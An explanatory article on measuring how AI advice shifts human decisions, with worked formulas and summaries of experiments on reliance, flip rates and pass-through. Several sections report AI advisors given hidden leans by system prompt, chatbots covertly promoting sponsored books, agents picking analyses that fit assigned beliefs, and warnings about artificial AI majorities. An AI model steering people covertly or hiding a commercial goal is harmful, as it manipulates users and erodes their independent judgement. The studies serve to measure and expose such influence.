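Suppose the errors of a person's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 and those of the advisor's have one of 10. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If the weight of advice is w, the variance of the error in the final estimate is

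(1 − w)² × 20² + w² × 10²

The first term is what remains of the person's own error, and the second is the error that comes in with the advice. The sum is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w) × 20² + 2w × 10², equals zero, which gives

best weight = person's error variance / (person's error variance + advisor's error variance)

Here it is 400/(400 + 100) = 0.8. The next table compares this weight with others. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error.

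| Weight of advice | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 (keep the first estimate) | 20.0 |
| 0.39 (the average in the 2023 meta-analysis) | 12.8 |
| 0.5 (average the two estimates) | 11.2 |
| 0.8 (the best weight) | 8.9 |
| 1 (adopt the advice) | 10.0 |

A weight of 0.39 would be far too low for this advisor, but about right for one whose error variance was roughly one and a half times the person's own. The average weight across many studies is therefore not enough to conclude that people generally underuse advice, because the right weight depends on how good the advice was.

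In practice, people don't know the two variances and have to guess how much better or worse the advisor is. In this example, a wrong weight w adds (w − 0.8)² × 500 to the error variance, so any weight between 0.6 and 1 gives a lower error variance than either averaging or full adoption. To choose a weight in that range, the person only has to estimate that the advisor's error variance is less than two thirds of their own, and it is actually a quarter.

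Averaging is hard to beat when the person and the advisor are almost equally good. If their standard deviations are 11 and 10, the best weight on the advice is 0.55, and only weights between about 0.50 and 0.60 do better than a plain average. Adopting the advice outright works best when the advisor is much better and the person notices this but greatly underestimates the difference. Suppose the person's standard deviation is 20 and the advisor's is 2, but the person thinks the advisor's error variance is half their own. The formula gives a weight of 0.67, which leaves a typical error of 6.8. Adopting the advice would reduce it to 2. Someone who asks a current chatbot for the date of a well-known event is probably in this position.

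The best weight on the advice depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are unrelated. A person and a chatbot may both have picked up the same wrong figure from the same websites, and then the person's first estimate adds less information. If the errors in the original example have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight rises from 0.8 to 1.

The assumption that the advisor is unbiased matters more for steering. Suppose someone sets the advisor to name figures that are 15 too high on average. The square of this bias, 225, counts as additional error, and the best weight falls to 400/(400 + 100 + 225), or 0.55. A person who doesn't know about the bias and keeps to 0.8 will end up 12 too high on average, but their typical error will be 15, still below the 20 they would have had without advice. Anyone who tested only whether the advisor made people more accurate would miss that it also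 pushed them all in the same direction.

### When a choice has a right answer

For choices, the usual standard is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues measure it with two ratios, both ideally 100%. Among cases where only the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Among cases where only the person was right, relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer.

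Suppose someone answers 100 two-option questions before and after seeing an AI's answers.

| Who was right at first | Questions | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Keeps all 60 answers |
| Only the AI | 20 | Switches on 8, refuses on 12 |
| Only the person | 10 | Switches on 3, refuses on 7 |
| Neither | 10 | Keeps all 10 answers |

Relative AI reliance is 8/20, or 40%, and relative self-reliance is 7/10, or 70%. The person's score rises from 70 to 75 because 8 switches helped and 3 hurt. Always following the AI would have given 80 right answers, despite a relative self-reliance of 0%. The ratios describe the person's behaviour, but they don't show by themselves whether the person should have switched more often.

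A high share of correct refusals can also be misleading, because someone who never changes their mind gets 100%. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. When people who saw only the AI's verdict initially disagreed with it, they rejected 72% of its wrong advice (their relative self-reliance). The researchers took this as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but they rejected correct advice almost as often. Subtracting the share of wrong advice people followed from the share of correct advice they followed, counting only cases of initial disagreement, helps show whether they can tell good advice from bad.

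| Experiment | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, verdict only | 29.6% | 28.1% | 1.5 |
| Schemmer and colleagues, verdict and highlighted words | 38.9% | 30.6% | 8.3 |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, one AI, income | 59% | 51% | 8 |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, one AI, reoffending | 36% | 27% | 9 |
| Tsuchiya and Baba, one AI, dating | 42% | 44% | −2 |

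By this measure, people in both experiments were poor at telling when the AI was right. Highlighting the words the AI had based its verdict on seems to have helped a little, but the increase in correct switches was only just significant. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations also raised appropriate reliance, by 2 to 4 points, but they led people to follow both correct and incorrect advice more often, by similar amounts. Appropriate reliance presumably improved because people more often followed an advisor that was usually right, not because they judged its advice better.

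Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed over 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnoses and the detection of fake videos. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They then adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. Because the AI was right in most of the disagreements, rejecting its advice so often lowered accuracy. Berger and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been about 4.5 percentage points higher if people had not been shown the advice and a second person had broken the tie whenever the first person and the AI disagreed, but this would also have taken more human work.

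People follow several advisors more when the advisors agree, but not necessarily more wisely. When Tsuchiya and Baba's participants disagreed with a panel of three AIs in the income task, they switched to its answer 84% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44% of the time if one AI dissented. Relative AI reliance was higher with a unanimous panel (90%, compared with 46%), but relative self-reliance was lower (21%, compared with 60%). The comparison wasn't randomised, and the profiles on which the AIs agreed may have differed in other ways from those on which they didn't. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could deploy many AIs to create an artificial majority. Testing each AI's influence separately could miss the effect of such a panel.

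### Comparing people with the best possible decision-maker

Counting right and wrong switches can lead to contradictory diagnoses. If a person with advice does worse than the AI alone, it seems they should have followed it more. But researchers often find that most of the errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) resolve this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by separating how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it.

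They define the reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, which is the switch rate. The appropriate level is that of an imaginary rational decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right given what the case looks like, and picks one. Anyone with a higher level over-relies on the AI, and anyone with a lower level under-relies on it.

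Suppose that 20 of the 30 disagreements in the example above are routine questions, of which the AI gets 18 right, and the other 10 are unusual ones, of which it gets only 2 right. The rational decision-maker follows the AI on the routine questions and the person on the unusual ones. This gives 18 + 8 = 26 right answers, or 86 including the 60 that both had right from the start. The appropriate reliance level is 20/30, or 67%. The person in the example switched to the AI's answer on 11 of the 30, or 37%, so they under-relied on the AI even though they also accepted wrong advice three times.

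The last step is to find the best score someone could get with only 11 switches. If all 11 are on routine questions, the expected score is about 79. The gap between 86 and 79 is the reliance loss, which comes from switching too rarely. The gap between 79 and the actual score of 75 is the discrimination loss, which comes from switching on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that combining the two sources of answers could add over the better one alone, which here is 86 − 80 = 6. This lets them compare experiments with different scoring.

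This distinction changes how to read earlier results. In one experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help, and explanations of the AI's answers didn't improve their scores. The researchers suspected that the explanations had caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and confirmed that people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their scores very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling these people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped.

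The method also weights errors by how much they reduce expected performance. Ignoring an AI that is right 51% of the time is a much smaller mistake than ignoring one that is right 95% of the time, but the two ratios of appropriate reliance count each wrong refusal equally. However, the rational benchmark is hard to calculate when each case is a different text, because nobody knows how often the AI would be right on cases exactly like it. Guo and colleagues' main estimates are based on a rational decision-maker who already knows the correct answers in the dataset, which sets an unrealistically high standard and exaggerates the loss. They also grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate, and their conclusions held.

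### Effects outside the chosen answer

All of these measures require the person to answer both times, but advice can also affect whether someone answers at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. A randomly chosen group could consult an AI. The researchers had picked the AI and the questions so that the AI's answers were almost always wrong.

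In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without the AI and 6% with it. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. The effect didn't depend on people asking for help, because the share still fell from 35% to 1% in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 28% of the questions correctly without the AI and 9% with it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 30 out of 100 without the AI and 76 with it.

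Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so saying "I don't know" was better than a bad guess. The fourth experiment reminded them of this before every question, but those with the AI still said "I don't know" only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without it. The accuracy figures imply that participants with the AI lost about 6 cents per question on average, while those without it lost about half a cent.

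A switch rate would miss much of this effect, because someone who would have said "I don't know" but instead repeats the AI's answer has no first answer to switch from. If researchers force everyone to give a first answer, they remove the effect they need to measure. The effect may be larger or smaller in ordinary use, since the advice was deliberately wrong. With a reliable advisor, fewer people saying "I don't know" could be an improvement.

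An advisor can also influence people by withholding advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight financial decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One randomly chosen group got AI advice on every decision. The other group read that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the first six decisions they saw "No advice available," though the researchers had picked those two at random. On the last two decisions, the AI in both groups always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen.

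Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, the earlier silences raised the switch rate on these last decisions from 38% to 53%. Among everyone else, the rate fell from 73% to 68%, which could be due to chance. The difference between the two groups' responses was statistically significant. Weighted by group size, the two changes cancel almost exactly, so a trial that reported only the average effect would have found no effect.

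The silences seem to have kept self-rated experts from following the advice less over time. In an exploratory analysis of questions they had initially got wrong, experts who always received advice followed it 57% of the time early on and 41% later, while those who experienced silences went from 61% to 67%. The group that experienced silences also found the advice less mentally demanding, but this accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the increase in switching. The experiment can't separate the effect of the silences from the effect of describing the AI as selective. Either way, a recommendation's influence depended on what the advisor had done several decisions earlier, which an audit that tests each recommendation in isolation would not detect.

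### Decisions without a right answer

In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, each decision had two equally good options. A rational decision-maker would have been indifferent between them, but the AI's advice still changed what people chose. When a participant had picked one option and the AI recommended the other, switching was neither a correction nor a mistake. Neither of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios covers such a case, because both the person and the AI were right.

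All the benchmarks in this section need a right answer. The best weight depends on error variances, which researchers can calculate only if they know the true values. Guo and colleagues' framework needs a score for every decision. Film details and hotel reviews meet these conditions, but *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. The choice between the two pension plans doesn't have one either. It depends on how much the employee values a guaranteed payout, and the returns in 30 years' time won't show whether it was reasonable to want the guarantee. If a chatbot gets 30% of the employees who preferred plan B to switch to plan A, researchers can measure that shift precisely but can't calculate whether it is too large.

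## Randomising which option the advisor favours

Researchers can measure steering even when both options are defensible. They flip a coin to decide which option the advisor argues for, then compare what people choose in the two groups. The model, the information it has and the task stay the same. If the groups' choices differ by more than chance would explain, the difference was caused by which option the advisor favoured.

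In the pension example, a random half of the employees would talk to a chatbot that leans towards plan A and the other half to one that leans towards plan B. Researchers don't need to know which plan is better, so they can use this design where they can't calculate appropriate reliance. They also don't need to ask employees for a first choice, because random assignment spreads those who already preferred plan A about evenly across the two groups.

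### The flip rate

The flip rate is the share of people who choose option A when the advisor favours A, minus the share who choose A when it favours B. In the earlier pension example, these shares are 55% and 30%, so the flip rate is 25 percentage points.

Studies often report how many decisions match the lean instead. If half of the participants get each lean, it is easy to convert one number into the other. Let a be the share choosing A under the A lean, and b the share choosing A under the B lean. People follow the lean if they choose A in the first case or B in the second, so the share who follow it is (a + 1 − b)/2. Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

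flip rate = a − b = 2 × share following the lean − 1

If people follow the lean 86% of the time, the flip rate is 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72, or 72 percentage points. In the simplest case, 86% choose A when the advice leans towards A and 14% choose it when the advice leans towards B, a difference of 72 points. The next table shows this case and three other invented ones.

| | Choose A under the A lean | Choose A under the B lean | Follow the lean | Flip rate |
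|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong influence, options equally popular | 86% | 14% | 86% | 72 points |
| Strong influence, A more popular | 96% | 24% | 86% | 72 points |
| No influence, options equally popular | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| No influence, A much more popular | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 points |

In the last row, the advisor influenced nobody, yet 90% of the decisions would have matched its advice if it had always favoured A. Choosing the lean by coin toss corrects for this, because A's popularity raises agreement in the group where the advisor favours A and lowers it by the same amount in the other group. With no influence, the share following the lean is therefore 50%, however popular A is.

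This works only if the two leans are equally common. If 70% of the participants in the last row got the A lean, 66% of the decisions would match the lean (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%), but the flip rate would still be zero. Random assignment rarely splits the leans evenly in a small trial, so the flip rate is the safer measure there.

Some of the 86% who follow the lean may have made the same choice without it. In the first row, 14% choose A even when the advisor argues for B. If nobody does the opposite of what the advisor favours, these people would choose A under either lean, another 14% would choose B under either lean, and the remaining 72% would choose whichever option the advisor favoured. If some people do the opposite, the share whose choice follows the advisor is higher, but at most 86%.

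### Fifty analysts and a farm cooperative

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume the expert still makes the decisions that matter when an AI agent writes the code and runs the numbers. Herdağdelen and colleagues tested this assumption in their trial with 50 causal inference practitioners.

Each participant played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative that subsidises a voluntary advisory service for its farms. The cooperative had to decide whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, reports that the board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3–4%. Participants received observational data on the farms and had to submit an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation. They worked for about an hour with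 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces a diagram of the five decisions they faced.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms that joined and farms that didn't (levels adjustment) | Compare how much the two groups changed over time (difference-in-differences) |
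| Which farms the estimate covers | All members of the cooperative | Only farms that enrolled |
| How to weight the farms | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue the service | Roll it out |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For example, if the service persuades farmers to buy more fertiliser, the yield per hectare may rise while the yield per dollar falls. Which matters more depends on what the cooperative wants.

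A separate coin flip for each participant and each decision determined which option the agent favoured. The agent received this position in a system prompt, a set of instructions that participants couldn't see. According to KIberblick, the instructions also required the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

Herdağdelen and colleagues registered four estimates, each measuring an effect of the agent's lean. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the lean had no effect.

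| Outcome | Effect of the lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing option A on the four analytical decisions (pooled flip rate) | +72 points | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation (flip rate) | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that doesn't fit one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken on an analytical decision | +53 points | below 0.001 |

The 72-point effect is far too large to be explained by chance. The trial has 200 analytical decisions, but each person made four of them, and those four may resemble each other, so the 200 carry less information than independent decisions would. Even if each person's four decisions counted as a single observation, a rough 95% interval would run from about 53 to 91 points. For the two non-significant results, the p-values imply intervals from about −1 to 35 points and from about −5 to 51 points. Both results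 are compatible with no effect or a large one.

### People who had already taken a side

When the agent argued against the side a participant had already taken, the participant switched to the agent's side 60% of the time. According to IT之家, the registered estimate of 53 points is the difference between this rate and the switching rate among participants whose agent agreed with them. This implies that about 7% of participants in the second group switched even though the agent supported their side.

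The ordinary switch rate counts everyone who changes their mind as having followed the advice, even those who would have changed it anyway. This comparison avoids that problem because a coin flip decided whether the agent agreed or disagreed with the participant, so such people should have been equally common in both groups. The agent's agreement probably also kept some people from changing their minds, in which case the 53 points include the effects of both disagreement and agreement.

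On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant did, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. The estimate for switching therefore seems to rest on less than a quarter of the decisions. The agent's lean had a smaller effect when participants had already taken a side (53 points) than across the analytical decisions overall (72 points), which suggests that having a position makes people somewhat harder to sway. But participants chose when to take a side, and may have done so on the questions they knew most about.

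Participants also did little to find out what the agent had left out. On 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Herdağdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to "making the case for only one option". They suggest that agents could give the best argument for each option or ask for the user's view first. The trial only compared advice favouring one option with advice favouring the other, so it can't show how much either change would help.

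### Influence on the recommendation through earlier steps

The agent's lean had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which may be due to chance. This result does not show that the agent had little influence on what participants recommended.

The coin flip for the recommendation was independent of the other four, so participants whose agent argued for a rollout had, on average, the same mix of earlier leans as those whose agent argued against one. The effects of those leans on the recommendation cancel out when the two groups are compared, leaving only the effect of arguing about the recommendation itself.

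Suppose the data show a 6% gain in yield per hectare but only a 1% gain in yield per dollar, and the board's threshold lies between the two. An agent can then nearly determine the recommendation, without mentioning it, by persuading the analyst to measure yield per hectare.

The exploratory analysis suggests that something like this happened. The four earlier leans predicted 82% of the recommendations, against a baseline of 61%, which is an improvement of about ten recommendations among 50 participants. Four leans can combine in 16 ways, with about three participants per combination, so a flexible prediction rule could partly fit chance patterns. The result is plausible because the leans changed the analyses so much, but the exact figure is uncertain.

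A trial could test the indirect effect by randomising once for the whole analysis. At every step, one group's agent would favour the options that lead to a rollout, and the other group's agent would favour the opposite ones. The flip rate for the recommendation would then include both the direct and indirect effects. Researchers would have to know in advance which options lead to a rollout, which is possible when they have created the data themselves.

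Assigning beliefs to AI agents can also change their analyses when they work alone. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* describes an experiment that gave agents different beliefs and logged every analysis they tried.

This 2026 paper reports that the agents tried different kinds of analysis depending on what they had been told to believe, and then tended to select a final analysis that fitted those beliefs. Someone who sees only the selected analysis can check it for mistakes and find none.

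### What the analysts said about their decisions

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they had to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Nobody suspected that the agent's position was assigned. Participants who followed the agent's lean every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other participants.

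These answers don't show that participants were hiding anything. A person who finds an argument convincing will naturally give it as their reason, whoever made it first. Participants who called the recommendation their own weren't necessarily wrong either, since the agent's direct effect on it was small and uncertain. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. But someone reading the written justifications could hardly have guessed that a coin flip had decided most of the analytical choices. Turner concludes that asking people how far they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture.

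### An agent told to take sides

The main limitation of the trial is that the agent had instructions to advocate for one option, so the 72 points measure how far an honest advocate can shift these decisions. A typical coding agent may present both options, or mention its preference only in passing, and would then probably have less influence.

Ordinary agents have preferences. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it options to favour, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Five decisions with two options each allow 32 combinations, so an agent choosing at random would pick any particular combination about 3% of the time.

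Such a consistent default matters because it pushes everyone in the same direction. In the trial, the coin made the agent argue for each option about equally often. Outside the trial, many teams may use the same model, and it may favour the same option for all of them. If 86% of analysts choose A when the agent argues for it and 14% when it argues against it, an agent that always favours A will lead 86 of 100 teams to the same choice. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn, according to IT之家, that this could create a false consensus. Teams may seem to confirm each other's findings when they have only followed the same model's advice.

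However, the option a model picks on its own doesn't indicate how strongly it will argue for that option with a person, as ChatGPT's behaviour in the donation experiment showed. To measure how much an agent's default lean influences people, researchers would have to compare the ordinary agent with one that leans the other way or presents both sides. A company could run the same comparison with live users.

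The trial also used a single task with synthetic data. Participants knew the methods but were new to farming, and just under a third had at most two years of professional analysis experience. Specialists who have debated yield per hectare for years might be harder to persuade. The effect did not reliably vary with research experience, self-rated expertise, education or trust in AI, but 50 participants are too few to rule out moderate differences.

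Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. This hardly matters for the 72-point result, which is too large to come from selective analysis. It would matter more if the trial's conclusions depended on a result near the 5% threshold, but the researchers report the 17-point result as non-significant.

Some analysts chose to do the task without AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. Because the group selected itself, its choices can't serve as a control arm that shows which options analysts prefer without an agent.

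Even if the agent caused the whole difference in quality, it could also be strongly steering people's decisions. An agent can prevent coding errors and still decide which of several defensible analyses gets done. A reviewer who looks only for flaws would rate such an agent very highly.

### Pass-through

The flip rate suits a choice between two options. When people choose an amount, such as the percentage of a pension to invest in shares, researchers can randomly assign them to two groups and have the advisor recommend a different amount to each. The pass-through is the difference between the groups' average decisions divided by the difference between the amounts recommended to them.

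Suppose one group of employees gets the advice to put 60% of their pension in shares, and another group gets the advice to put in 40%. On average, the first group chooses 54% and the second 46%. The pass-through is

(54 − 46) / (60 − 40) = 8/20 = 0.4

so 40% of the difference in advice shows up in the decisions.

Nobody had to ask these employees what they would have chosen before the advice. To see why, suppose that their first estimates would have averaged 50% and that they move 40% of the way to whatever the advisor recommends. The group averages are then

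0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 60 = 54

0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 40 = 46

The term 0.6 × 50 is the same in both lines, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. Random assignment makes the average first estimate the same in both groups apart from chance, so researchers don't need to know it.

This avoids several problems with the weight of advice. If everyone would have added 3 points after reconsidering anyway, the averages become 57 and 49, and the pass-through is still 0.4. An employee who already wanted exactly 60% doesn't cause a division by zero, because the denominator is the distance between the two recommendations, not the distance from each person's first estimate to the advice. Researchers also don't have to ask people for a first estimate, which they may then be reluctant to change.

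A drawback of pass-through is that it describes only groups. Like an average weight of advice, it can hide a mix of people who adopt the advice and people who ignore it. To see that mix, researchers still need to know each person's judgement before the advice.

### Two models and one pension menu

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured pass-through among 400 South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who bear the investment risk in their workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products after reading each product's past returns, risk grade and volatility. They then saw an AI's recommended portfolio and could revise their own. A bonus depended on how the portfolio performed.

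Choi and colleagues gave the same product information to two OpenAI models, both among the most capable available at the time of the experiment in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo produced a fairly aggressive portfolio concentrated in risky products, while GPT-4o produced a more conservative and diversified one. Each participant saw one of the two portfolios, chosen at random, and was not told which model had produced it. The researchers separately randomised whether the portfolio came with a short explanation. They preregistered their analysis.

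A portfolio of eleven products isn't a single number, so they placed each one on a line on which the conservative recommendation is 0 and the aggressive recommendation is 1. The usual way to do this is to find the point on the line closest to the portfolio. With only three products, suppose the conservative advice is 20% shares, 40% bonds and 40% cash, and the aggressive advice is 60%, 20% and 20%. The difference between them is (40, −20, −20). Someone who chooses 40% shares, 40% bonds and 20% cash differs from the conservative advice by (20, 0, −20). The person's position is then

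(20 × 40 + 0 × (−20) + (−20) × (−20)) / (40² + 20² + 20²) = 1,200/2,400 = 0.5

This person is halfway along the line, although the exact midpoint would have been 40% shares, 30% bonds and 30% cash. The extra 10 points in bonds instead of cash don't affect the person's position, because the two recommendations don't differ in that way.

The two recommendations are one unit apart on this line, so the pass-through is the difference between the groups' average positions. It was about 0.37, and the data rule out both no pass-through and full pass-through. The estimate hardly changed when Choi and colleagues adjusted for participants' first portfolios and other characteristics.

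The advice changed how much risk people took. Those who saw the aggressive portfolio chose more high-risk products, fewer protected ones and fewer products overall. On these measures, the gap between the two groups' choices was 28% to 40% of the gap between the recommendations. Participants with the aggressive advice expected higher returns and bore more risk, but the trade-off between the two was not detectably different, as measured by the Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe investment, divided by the volatility). Whether that is good for someone depends on how much risk they want to take.

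Participants had chosen a portfolio before seeing the advice, so Choi and colleagues could break down the pass-through of 0.37. After the advice, 81% revised their portfolios. Of these, 95% moved toward the recommendation, and on average the revisers covered about half the distance to it. Multiplying 0.81 by 0.5 gives about 0.4, close to the pass-through. Participants who wrongly believed that their first portfolio was better than the recommendation in every respect revised as much as the others, but their changes followed the advice less. Choi and colleagues asked about this belief only after the decision, so it may be a result of rejecting the advice rather than a reason for it.

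The short explanation had no detectable effect on the pass-through, but arguments may still matter in other settings. Participants read one fixed paragraph and couldn't ask about it, whereas the coding agent in the farm trial could answer questions and carry out the analysis it argued for.

### Comparing the two experiments

The flip rate is a special case of pass-through, which is the difference in decisions divided by the difference in advice. If we score option A as 1 and option B as 0, advice for A and advice for B differ by one unit, so pass-through equals the flip rate. It was 0.72 in the farm trial and 0.37 in the pension experiment.

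The gap doesn't show that the coding agent was twice as persuasive, because pension savers could compromise but analysts had to pick one option. Suppose ten analysts slightly prefer yield per hectare, and a small push would make them prefer yield per dollar. An agent that gives them this push changes all ten choices while barely changing their opinions. Flip rates are therefore highest when people are close to indifferent, which is more likely when both options are defensible. The pension savers had also all committed to a first portfolio, whereas most analysts heard the agent's view before stating their own.

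Pass-through can also vary with the advice, since people tend to give less weight to advice far from their own view. Suppose employees who would have put 50% in shares move to 54% after advice of 60%, but only to 58% after advice of 90%. The pass-through between these two recommendations is 4/30, or 0.13, although the advice of 60% moved people 40% of the way towards it. Choi and colleagues' 0.37 applies to the two portfolios they tested, and a much riskier recommendation might have had a lower pass-through.

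Both measures miss any influence that the two versions of the advisor have in common. If both pension models had recommended 10 percentage points more in shares than they did, employees in both groups might have taken more risk, and the pass-through could still have been 0.37. Measuring this shared influence requires a control group that gets no advice.

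## Trials in which the advisor has a hidden goal

Suppose the company behind plan A secretly instructs the pension chatbot to promote it. To measure the effect, researchers can randomly assign some employees to this chatbot and the rest to a neutral chatbot or a plain web page with both brochures, then compare the share of each group that chooses A. Unlike a flip rate, which compares two advisors that both take a side, this design includes a control group that isn't exposed to the promotion, so it can measure how far the promotion moves people from the choices they would otherwise have made.

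Participants usually learn the advisor's goal only in a debriefing at the end, because people who know that an advisor is promoting something may discount what it says.

### A bookshop with random sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 American e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software secretly marked as sponsored a random fifth of the books they saw, and the five conditions differed in how they promoted these books.

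| Condition | How it promoted the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | A search engine put them at the top of each page of results | 22.4% |
| Chat placement | A chatbot showed them first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chat persuasion | A chatbot showed them first and tried to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| Labelled persuasion | The same, with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
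| Concealed persuasion | A chatbot tried to persuade people without letting them notice | 40.7% |

Each condition had about 400 participants. Those in the four chat conditions talked to one of five models, chosen at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2. The models did not differ significantly within any condition, but with only about 80 people per model, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 points.

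Sponsored books were chosen at random, which gives the experiment a baseline of 20%. Whenever a chatbot searched the catalogue, it received the five best matches, and the software picked one at random as the sponsored book. In the search engine, the software picked two of the ten books on each page. Every book therefore had a one in five chance of being sponsored, however good it was. Someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time, even if they chose carefully. If publishers had paid to sponsor their bestsellers instead, half of the participants might have picked a sponsored book without being influenced by the promotion.

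The 22.4% in the search condition is not significantly above this baseline. The 26.8% for chat placement is, but it doesn't differ significantly from the search result (a gap of 4.4 points, 95% interval −3.9 to 12.7). Switching from a search engine to a chatbot seems to have mattered fairly little by itself. The instruction to persuade added another 34.4 points.

The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, but this may be due to chance. The interval runs from a reduction of 15.2 points to an increase of 3.8, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled and concealed conditions two weeks after the other three, so participants weren't randomly assigned to see labels or not. But they recruited everyone in the same way, so the two groups were probably similar.

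Concealment had a clearer effect. The share of people who chose a sponsored book was 20.5 percentage points lower with chatbots that had to hide their intent than with chatbots that could promote openly, but it was still about twice what chance would produce.

### Keeping the book or taking a dollar

People may accept a recommendation without caring much about the result. To test this, Salvi and colleagues let participants choose between the book and a $1 bonus. They then revealed which books were sponsored and let participants choose again.

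| Condition | Kept the book at first | Change after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 33.1% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 30.3% | −3.2 points |
| Chat persuasion | 37.6% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.7% | −5.0 points |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | −5.2 points |

None of the differences in the first column is statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had really convinced people, because those who had merely gone along with the chatbot should have been quicker to take the money.

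That is plausible, but a chatbot that praises a mediocre book can also raise what a person thinks it is worth, at least until they start reading. Equal shares could mean that the sponsored books suited people just as well, or that the sales talk was persuasive. The test also only requires a book to be worth more than a dollar to the participant. About two thirds of participants preferred the dollar, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. In a pilot with a $2 bonus, almost everyone took the money.

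The debriefing changed few decisions overall, but it had a noticeable effect on people who had at first kept their book. Once they knew about the sponsorship, 26 of about 152 in the chat persuasion condition gave the book up (17%), compared with 10 of about 133 in the search condition (8%).

Some of this may be a reaction to the debriefing, which presented the experiment as a study of AI manipulation. The share of people who kept their book also fell by 3.2 points in the chat placement condition, where the chatbot had described every book neutrally. The difference between 3.2 and 5.2 could easily be due to chance. People who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout gave up their books about as often as those who hadn't.

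### Who noticed the promotion

Before the debriefing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion and, if so, which books they thought the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored, or zero if the participant reported no bias.

| Condition | Reported bias | Right about the books, if they reported bias | Detection score |
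|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

The score is roughly the product of the two columns before it. In the chat persuasion condition, for example, 22.3% × 80.1% is 17.9%. Most people missed the promotion, but those who noticed it usually knew which books were being promoted.

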